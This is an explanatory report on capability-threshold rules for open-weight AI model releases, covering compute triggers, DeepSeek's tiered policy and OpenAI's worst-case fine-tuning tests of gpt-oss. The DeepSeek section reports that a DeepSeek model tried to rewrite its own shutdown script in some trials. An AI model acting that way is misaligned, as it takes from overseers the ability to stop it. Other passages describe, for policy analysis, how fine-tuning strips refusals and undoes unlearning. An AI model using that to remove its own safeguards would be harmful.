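# Capability thresholds for releasing open-weight AI models and their effects on openness

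## What open-weight models are and what a capability threshold does

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A capability threshold is a level of ability, measured or presumed, above which a rule imposes duties on a model's developer, such as testing for dangerous capabilities before release. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have adopted or proposed such rules, which exempt developers of models below the threshold from most or all of the duties. Much of what a regulator can ask of an AI company assumes that the company runs its model as a service and can change or withdraw it later. Once a company publishes the weights, it cannot change or withdraw the copies other people hold.

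### Weights, fine-tuning and self-hosting

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a series of calculations, and the weights are the numbers that determine the result. During training, the developer feeds the model a very large number of examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs serve the chosen objective. In a 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, described weights as encoding what a model has learned.

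The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Changing a finished model costs far less. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, such as medical notes or texts in a minority language. Other methods need no new data. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, pruning removes some of them, and merging combines several models into one.

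Whoever holds the weights can also choose where to run them. Self-hosting means running a model on hardware that the user owns or rents. The user then doesn't have to send prompts or documents to the developer, which matters in fields such as healthcare and finance. Some open-weight models fit on a personal device and others need specialised hardware, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found that some of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, were about 400 times larger than others. A company without suitable machines can pay a hosting firm to run an open-weight model, but it then depends on a supplier again, though not necessarily the developer.

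### From closed service to fully open release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out, in order, several arrangements between a secret model and a fully open one. The model is closed in each of the following four. A developer may keep a model to itself, as Google did with Flamingo, or offer it only through an application, as Midjourney does with its image generator. It may let customers send requests from their own software through a programming interface (API), as Anthropic did with Claude 4. It may also let customers fine-tune the model through the API without holding the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

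Llama 4 from Meta and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek are open-weight models, which means their developers published the weights but not the training data or training code. A fully open release also includes the data and code and places no restrictions on use. BLOOM, from the research project BigScience, is not quite fully open because its licence restricts some uses.

Press reports often describe all downloadable models as "open source". Özcan and colleagues object that the term overstates how much developers disclose, since nobody can rebuild a model from its weights alone. The licences also differ from open-source licences. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for corporate clients by the law firm Cooley, warns of custom terms that limit commercial use or forbid using a model's outputs to train a competing model. Companies with lawyers are more likely to comply with such terms than other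 users are. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. For a regulator worried about misuse, whether the weights can be downloaded therefore matters more than the licence.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

The operator of a closed model can check who its customers are, filter what they type and what the model returns, limit the number of requests and close accounts. A downloaded model comes with none of these safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI, examines how this affects existing safety practice. It adapts an earlier framework for advanced models in general, which relied on identity checks, API filters and oversight of where customers deployed the model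 to manage intermediate risk. All of these measures require the developer to control the point where users access the model. A hosting company can restore some of these safeguards, but users who host the model themselves must supply their own or go without. Cooley advises companies to treat monitoring and content filters as their own responsibility.

Training leaves some safeguards in the weights themselves, chiefly a tendency to refuse harmful requests and, where the developer filtered the training data, gaps in dangerous knowledge. Users can tamper with these too. According to Tse and colleagues, a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods of making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Filtering the training data is much harder to undo. Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident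 when they fine-tune it on harmless material. Most people who want an unsafe version need no skill to get one, because one competent team can strip the safeguards and publish the result.

The contrast with closed models has limits. People also trick closed models into giving forbidden answers, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that customers can remove a closed model's safeguards when its developer lets them fine-tune it. Running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes so much computing power and expertise that Tse and colleagues expect the danger of malicious modification to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

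A developer can switch off a closed model but cannot withdraw weights it has already published. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). If a model's weights are public, Hugging Face or GitHub can delete a listing, which puts off many casual users, but copies survive on private disks and file-sharing networks. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution. A developer can also post a corrected version of a model but cannot make anyone install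 it. Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter against restrictions, acknowledges that developers cannot control weights after release.

A developer can always release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. A rule meant to keep dangerous weights out of circulation therefore has to apply before release.

### Marginal risk

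Most analysts judge the danger of a particular release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what closed models, other open models and existing tools already allow. The possibility of misuse alone is too broad a test, because almost any capable tool can help a criminal, including search engines and chemistry textbooks. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a model that describes dangerous pathogens accurately. If the same facts are on Wikipedia, withholding the model's weights does not protect anyone from their misuse.

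NTIA adopted this measure so as not to burden open-weight models with stricter limits than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It counted a risk as marginal only under three conditions:

- the risk is greater with widely available weights than with closed ones;
- it is greater than the risk from less capable AI models and from other technologies, such as search engines;
- it goes beyond the risk from weights that are already public.

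The condition about weights already in circulation exists because releasing weights cannot be undone. Blocking a new model achieves little if an equally capable one is already on thousands of hard drives.

To estimate marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues propose that the analyst first name the threat and the likely attackers, then describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defences could meet it, and states the remaining uncertainties. In early 2024 they tried the procedure on two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the team knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real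 people, because fine-tuned open models let people without expertise produce pictures of a specific person, and many of these models ran on a phone or laptop.

The finding on software vulnerabilities describes the models available at the time. The UK government's AI Security Institute has since compared open and closed models on cyber tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that recent open models performed like leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. With a short lag, much of what an open model can do is already available from closed models, which lowers the marginal risk of releasing it, but the open model can be downloaded and used without the monitoring that comes with closed models.

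Marginal risk has weaknesses as a measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases can each add a little risk and together add a great deal. Comparing each new model only with the one before misses that total. NTIA itself cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. Evidence of marginal risk is also thin. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear. The best evidence about a model tends to arrive after its release, when a restriction can no longer help.

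### Trigger, duty and consequence

A threshold rule consists of a trigger, a duty and a consequence. The trigger determines which models the rule covers, and may be a score on a test of dangerous skills, the amount of computation used in training, or closeness to the best models available. Models above the threshold are called covered models, and the rest are exempt. The developer of a covered model has a duty to disclose information, test the model, or get approval before release. The consequence is what happens if the result is bad, ranging from nothing to a ban on publication, with extra safeguards or a delay in between.

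The duty and the consequence largely determine how burdensome a rule is, but public debate tends to concentrate on the trigger. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory testing of all "sufficiently capable" models. His proposal includes a trigger and a duty but no consequence.

The same capability threshold can trigger different duties. Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of an invented model, Heron, and a rule covers every model that can complete a certain set of hacking tasks, as Heron can. If the rule requires disclosure, the developer publishes its own test results and the weights on the same day. If it requires testing, the developer first pays specialists to fine-tune Heron for hacking and measure what a determined attacker could get out of it. It publishes the weights two months later, whatever the specialists find, unless the rule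 attaches a consequence to their findings. If the rule requires approval, the developer cannot publish the weights until an agency agrees, and a bad test result may block their release permanently.

Suppose the tests go badly and the rule requires a remedy. If Heron were a closed model, its developer could block hacking requests, screen customers and still release it. Those remedies aren't available with open weights, but the developer could retrain the model, publish a weaker one, or offer Heron as a service, in which case it would no longer be an open-weight model.

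The framework by Tse and colleagues, which is guidance, not law, shows the same effect. In its green zone, developers publish the weights with documentation and basic safety practices, and in its red zone they suspend the release. In the yellow zone between them, developers can stage the release, give access to vetted researchers, or offer a hosted service while they evaluate whether to publish the weights. A member of the public who wants to download the model therefore has to wait, possibly for a long time. The framework also recommends a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, because more people can reach and alter them. For models well below the frontier, it recommends only simplified evaluation and industry self-governance.

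### Why the matter became urgent in July 2026

In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the leading US models at a fraction of the cost, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported that within a week a White House adviser accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, and the Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. US technology companies responded with the open letter against restrictions. Whether to limit models that anyone can download had been a fairly remote question, but it now applied to a model close to the best available.

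When a threshold rule covers an open model, the developer must pay for tests and delay the release. The greater loss may fall on companies that planned to run the model themselves and must now wait, use a weaker one or buy a closed service. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that US rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones. The usual answer to this objection is to exempt weaker models. Whether that is enough depends on how much of companies' savings and independence comes from weaker models rather than from the strong ones a rule would cover.

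## How a rule decides which models must be tested

Lawmakers, agencies and companies use five main kinds of trigger to separate covered models from exempt ones, and some rules combine several. The triggers differ in what must be measured, who measures it, and how early the developer learns the result. Timing matters especially for open weights, because a developer who learns only after publishing a model that it is covered can no longer withhold the weights.

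| Trigger | What someone measures | Who measures it | When the developer knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | The developer | Before training starts | A poor guide to capability |
| Capability tests | Scores on dangerous tasks | The developer or outside testers | After training | Results vary with the tests and the testers' skill |
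| Comparison with existing models | The gap between the new model and chosen reference models | Usually the developer | Shortly before release | The reference models keep improving |
| Developer size | Revenue, staff or spending | The developer's accountants | When the accounts are ready | Unrelated to what the model can do |
| Designation | Whatever the authority considers relevant | A public authority | When the authority decides | Hard to predict, and possibly too late |

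### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Engineers usually estimate it for language models with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) the model processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model takes about two, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

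Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which covers Meta's model. Several American laws and bills use 10^26, which exempts it. Meta could have worked out both results before training began, because a model of that size reaches 10^25 after about 4.1 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 41 trillion. An authority can also roughly check a developer's compute figure against the number of chips used and how long they ran.

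Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the active ones. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Using the total in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 and lead to the wrong conclusion that the model was covered. Press reports tend to give the total. 字母榜's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026) puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion total parameters, but that figure alone is not enough to calculate the model's training compute.

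### Why compute misstates capability

DeepSeek V3 was trained with less than a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, but in DeepSeek's own tests it equalled the Llama model on general knowledge and clearly beat it in mathematics. A threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations covers the Llama model but exempts V3, even though V3 is the stronger of the two.

Better algorithms are one reason that equally capable models can fall below a compute threshold over time. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. At the central estimate, a developer needs an eighth as much compute after two years. If a model once took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, an equally capable one would then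 take 10^25, and any further progress would put it below the European threshold.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, widens the gap. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples produced mainly with DeepSeek's own larger models. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems on a 2024 American mathematics contest for school students, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's closed model o1-mini. Alibaba's original training run took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula. That figure excludes the compute used for DeepSeek's larger models, though a rule could require developers to add it.

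DeepSeek's work on R1 in 2025 measured the effect of later training and of extra computation at run time. The company further trained the base version of V3 by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The model's score on the same mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. By DeepSeek's later account, the extra training took about 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of what V3 had needed. The team then had the model attempt each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised the score to 86.7% without further training. The contest has only 30 problems, and a gain in mathematics does not imply a gain in hacking, but the jump is far too large to be chance. A rule that counts only the original training run would not account for it.

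These methods are a bigger problem for open-weight models because others can apply them after the developer has finished its count. A model that was below the threshold at release may later become more capable.

Compute can also overstate ability. A badly designed training run uses as many operations as a good one. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 4 fell short of expectations in 2025. They also regard model size as an imperfect but useful proxy, because much larger models are often more capable. Compute thresholds are usually defended in the same way, as imperfect but useful. A developer can calculate compute cheaply and early, so a rule can use it to decide who must carry out expensive tests, and the test results can then be used to judge how dangerous the model is. That works as long as dangerous models rarely fall below the threshold, which the results from 2025 make hard to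 assume.

### Capability tests

A rule can set its threshold in terms of dangerous skills instead of the proxy. Several AI companies already do this in their own policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

New legislation builds such company policies into reporting requirements, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. If the law leaves the threshold to a company's own policy, the developer decides what counts as dangerous and then tests whether its model meets that definition. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own framework, according to Özcan and colleagues, and the framework did not require it to publish one.

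A developer learns a model's capability score only after paying for most of its training. The developer can test partly trained versions along the way, but the finished model may score higher. The score also depends on how hard the testers try, since a model that fails a hacking task with simple instructions may succeed with better tools or some fine-tuning. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model is harmless, because the test may have been too weak.

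Different companies also use different tests. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues contrast this with DeepSeek, which updated R1 that May and published the weights with few constraints. The updated R1 outscored Opus 4 on combined general benchmarks. They conclude that one company can release, with little testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. The comparison suggests this but does not prove it, because general benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, and R1 might have stayed below Anthropic's threshold. Outsiders could not check, because Anthropic had not disclosed its specific tests and thresholds.

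Specialists do not always agree on how urgent a danger is. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on biological misuse. The US National Academies of Sciences looked mainly at specialised protein-design tools and found that these tools could not produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. The RAND Corporation looked at general language models and warned that they were fast approaching expert performance in biology. Both concluded that an attacker still needed considerable expertise. Regulators who based a rule on the National Academies report would favour continued monitoring, while those who used RAND's would favour early prevention.

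### Developer size and designation

Some criteria concern the developer instead of the model. California's law on advanced AI, for instance, adds a revenue test to its compute threshold for its heaviest duties. The revenue test is meant to spare universities and start-ups the cost of testing, and developers can check their accounts to see whether they meet it. But a small company can build a strong model cheaply through distillation, and the weights are just as dangerous when a small company releases them. Revenue is an especially awkward measure for open-weight models because a developer that gives its model away may earn little from it while hosting firms and other users make the money.

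A public authority can also designate a model, deciding case by case that the duties apply. The European Commission has this power alongside its compute threshold. Designation lets an authority act on evidence that no formula captures, such as a classified report of an attack or an unexpectedly strong result from a small model. The US Commerce Department's export order of June 2026 was similar in that it applied to two named models.

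This flexibility creates uncertainty for developers. A developer that plans to publish weights needs to know months ahead whether it will have to pay for tests, but under pure designation it can only guess. The authority must also learn of a model before release, or the designation will come too late to keep the weights private.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

A relative threshold is defined by comparison with the best models now available. METR (2025) gives a small example, a framework in which the duty to protect a model's unreleased weights doesn't apply if a better open-weight model is on the market. Protecting the weights would achieve little in that case, because a thief could download the better model instead.

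DeepSeek has built a release policy on such comparisons. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its "systemic risk management policy" on its website. The policy is an internal company rule that no regulator enforces and that DeepSeek can change at any time. By the next day the document had disappeared from the site, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) by the Shanghai news outlet 观察者网, which worked from copies that users had saved. Its removal makes the policy's standing uncertain.

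DeepSeek compares each new model with two reference groups, the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed models that customers can reach through an API. It does so separately in four areas of risk:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical and biological weapons;
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving large numbers of people or swaying powerful decision-makers;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

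The rule places a model in one of three tiers in each area. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the model's overall ranking does not count. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) says this is because a model that is mediocre on average may still lead the field in one dangerous skill.

| Tier | Where the model stands | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
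|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without the hosted service's filters, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

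A red line is a level of danger that the company commits not to cross. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. The framework has five red lines across the four areas. Each specifies the setting in which people use the model, who might cause the harm and what the model would enable them to do.

For an L2 model, DeepSeek must prioritise safeguards that still work after release, according to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). This favours filtering the training data over using filters on the company's servers. DeepSeek must also consider releasing the weights in stages. It keeps an L3 model's weights private by default, unless the analysis shows a comfortable margin below the red line. When the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove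 the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model through its website and API and whether to publish the weights. Approval for the hosted service does not carry over to the weights. In a recent outside evaluation, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's filters and in 12% with them, ChinaTechNews reports. The same model could therefore be approved for the hosted service but not for release of its weights.

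Suppose Heron, the invented model from the previous section, solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks, while the strongest open-weight model solves 55 and the leading closed model solves 70. This makes Heron L2 for cyberattacks. It is L1 for chemistry, biology and loss of control, where it is weaker than existing open-weight models. But it is as persuasive as the best closed model, so it is L3 for manipulation. Its weights then need the L3 safety margin for manipulation, even though Heron is behind the leading models at nearly everything else.

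The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The company keeps the teams that evaluate safety separate from those that manage releases. Even so, DeepSeek's own employees decide whether it may publish its best product. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety and commercial interests conflict.

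Outsiders will find the tiers hard to check. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses. It does promise a statement with each model that lists the risks it assessed, summarises the results and explains the decision to release. Readers can judge whether that explanation is plausible, but they may not be able to work out the tier themselves.

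The comparison with closed models also has a technical weakness. DeepSeek can remove the filters from its own model before testing it, but it can test a competitor's model only through the competitor's service. If that service blocks requests about weapons, the closed model will look less capable than it is. DeepSeek's model would then reach L3 too easily, which errs on the side of caution but could keep weights private unnecessarily.

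### Fixed and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold stays the same until lawmakers or the company that set it change it, so it covers more models each year as models improve. Suppose a rule covers any model that solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. In January, the strongest open-weight model solves 40 tasks and a new model, Heron, solves 45, so Heron is exempt. In June, a competitor publishes a model that solves 55, and Heron's developer finishes a second version that solves 54. The rule covers this second version, although anyone can already download the competitor's slightly better model.

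A relative rule that covers every model at or above the strongest open-weight one gives the opposite results. It covers the first Heron, which would have been the most capable hacking model available for download, and exempts the second. This makes sense in terms of marginal risk, because the second version adds little to what attackers already have. But the threshold for special review has risen from 40 tasks to 55 in six months, and nobody had to show that a model solving 54 tasks was safe.

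The level rises when DeepSeek approves an L2 or L3 model, or when another developer with looser rules publishes a stronger one. Publishing an exempt L1 model doesn't raise it, because an L1 model is by definition weaker than the strongest open-weight model. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, the head of the US software company Vercel called it the strongest open-weight model in the world. In every area where K3 did set a new record, it became easier for the next DeepSeek model to qualify as L1, regardless of what testing Moonshot had done. A relative threshold therefore tends to follow the least cautious of the leading developers.

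DeepSeek has partly guarded against this. Its red lines refer to the harm a model could do and do not move when competitors publish. According to 程, its risk estimates must record cumulative as well as marginal risk, which addresses the danger that many small steps add up. But models in the L1 tier need no red-line analysis, so if another company's open-weight model has already crossed a red line, DeepSeek can release a slightly weaker model under the standard procedure. The company could still block the release if it judged the remaining risk unacceptable, but the L1 classification would not prompt a closer look.

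A fixed capability threshold covers more new models as AI improves. The UK AI Security Institute measured a short lag between closed and open models on cyber tasks, which suggests that if a regulator set the limit at the level of today's best closed model, open-weight models might reach it in about half a year. Within a few years, the limit could cover most new general-purpose models, including ones that companies regard as ordinary. An agency can raise the limit, but each time it must say publicly that a level it once considered dangerous is now acceptable. An increase may be justified if defences have improved or the earlier fear was exaggerated, but it may also simply reflect pressure from developers who do not want to pay for tests.

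A relative threshold keeps the number of covered models fairly steady, because only models near the frontier come close to it. Smaller developers can expect to be exempt while they remain behind, but they cannot know at the start of training where the reference point will be at the end. Delaying a release may help a developer, because a competitor's release can move the waiting model from L2 to L1.

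### The tiered-release proposal in *Beyond the Binary*

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues proposed a broader system in which developers would open a model in proportion to the evidence that doing so is safe, rather than choosing between open and closed. Most models would stay freely downloadable, and developers would not have to withdraw existing ones. For frontier models above a defined safety threshold that offer clear scientific benefit, developers could restrict downloads to researchers whose credentials they had checked. Özcan and colleagues point to UK Biobank and dbGaP, two biomedical databases that give vetted researchers access on condition that they protect the data. Other users could experiment with a model in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, without receiving the weights.

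DeepSeek makes these judgments itself, whereas Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to lead in developing the thresholds and test methods. They favour international standards in the long run but consider the formal process too slow to keep up with AI. In the meantime, they recommend the safety case, an approach used by the UK institute. In a safety case, the developer sets out precise claims about a model's safety, the evidence for each and the argument connecting them. An evaluator can then dispute a particular step, which is harder with a score alone or an unexplained tier.

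The proposal gives no number for the threshold and leaves open whether it should be fixed or relative. Developers would also have to pay for vetting, monitoring and secure infrastructure while giving the model away. Vetted access would help a university laboratory more than a company that wants to run a model on its own servers, because the company has no research credentials. A sandbox would leave the company dependent on its operator. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too capable for any safe form of openness, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

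## What testing involves when anyone can change the model

A capability score applies to the version of a model that the testers used. Testers can evaluate a closed model as customers will receive it, with its filters and trained refusals in place. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it, so its score is a poor guide to what people will be able to do with it.

### Why testers look for the worst case

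*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tested gpt-oss-120b, the company's open-weight model, on long-form questions about biological threats. The model scored about 0% because it refused to answer. The researchers then trained a copy to comply and to perform better in biology, and it scored above 20%, their rough estimate of an expert's score. A regulator who saw only the original result might have thought the model couldn't help with biological threats.

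Testing a model only by asking it questions shows the minimum it can do. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to measure the most capability a well-resourced user could get from the weights by fine-tuning them, and they call this a necessary step before open release. They would evaluate a closed model as its provider runs it, with refusals and monitoring in place. They also cite evidence that the difference between a model with and without its safeguards grows with size, so refusals hide more capability in the largest models.

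The same rule can therefore allow a model as a hosted service but not as a download. Suppose a rule forbids any release that lets users complete more than 50 of 100 hacking tasks. Filters on the hosted version of Heron, a hypothetical model, limit users to 20. Without filters and refusals, Heron completes 55, and with further training it completes 65. The developer may sell access to Heron but may not publish its weights.

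This assumes that the safeguards on the hosted version work. A fair test of a service should include attempts to get around them. When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 in biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to approximate what an attacker could get from the service by bypassing its safeguards.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, together with the study by Wallace and colleagues. The study was the first detailed example of worst-case testing before an open release. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model until it reached "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. Under OpenAI's policy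 on severe risks, a model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they already have, in creating known biological threats.

The team concentrated on biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks models' ability to improve themselves, but the team considered gpt-oss far from the High level in that category and doubted that a little extra training would enable it to reach that level.

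The team imagined a skilled attacker with good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained copies of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to do better at tasks in each domain. The resulting copies refused almost no unsafe requests and kept their general ability. OpenAI did not release them.

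The researchers compared the results with o3, which OpenAI had already judged below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. In biology, the modified gpt-oss came close to o3 on some tests and usually matched or slightly outperformed the best of the three open-weight models.

| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Modified gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
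|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly above all three |
| Four outside tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio | About level on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, the only one tested |

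In cybersecurity, the extra training made hardly any difference. The model's score on professional-level problems from hacking competitions rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Other ways of improving the model's performance added at most four percentage points. The team estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level problem to solve three-quarters of them. The released model had never refused these tasks, so training it not to refuse gained nothing. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

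OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either domain even after this training. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already public, but judged the marginal risk small. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

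The study probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because the team did not give the rival open models the same extra training and so underestimated what attackers could already do with them. But the team used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than it did. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for difficult steps in an attack, and some margins of error spanned several points.

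Outsiders had a limited role. METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI considered only proposals it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR counts eight. When METR asked for clear criteria for the High level, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check much of the method but not the level the model had to stay below. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

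### How developers tested later open models

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for additional safety testing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within weeks of the model's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. They also consider OpenAI's approach insufficient, because the company compared its model with a baseline that changes over time, used its own internal framework and made the decision without external oversight.

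A wider survey suggests that thorough testing is rare. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., RAND, 2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. It used four standards of "proportional evaluation", meaning evaluation suited to the particular risks of open weights. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none. The count treats every family alike, although a small model far behind the frontier needs less scrutiny than a leading one. It also doesn't measure how many of the models that fell short are dangerous.

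Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher who co-wrote the RAND study, describes a similar problem in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. He says that researchers have repeatedly shown that tampering works, but that developers have been slow to adopt tests for it and that specialists are unsure which tests are best.

Some developers became more cautious in 2026, but not all of them published much evidence. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* commits it to robust safety testing and staged releases. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories. The company, however, withheld the weights of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing that model.

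Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk that people could use the model for harm as well as good. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered the model through its API, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later test, from October 2026, in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates. Z.AI may have known of this ability and considered the marginal risk acceptable, but the staged release did not keep a model with real offensive skill from becoming public.

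### The November 2026 framework

Z.AI also co-wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI. Published in November 2026, it asks developers to weigh four factors together:

- the deployment environment, meaning where people use the model and under what controls;
- the threat source, meaning who or what could cause harm with it;
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model can do without additional safeguards;
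- societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand the harm and recover.

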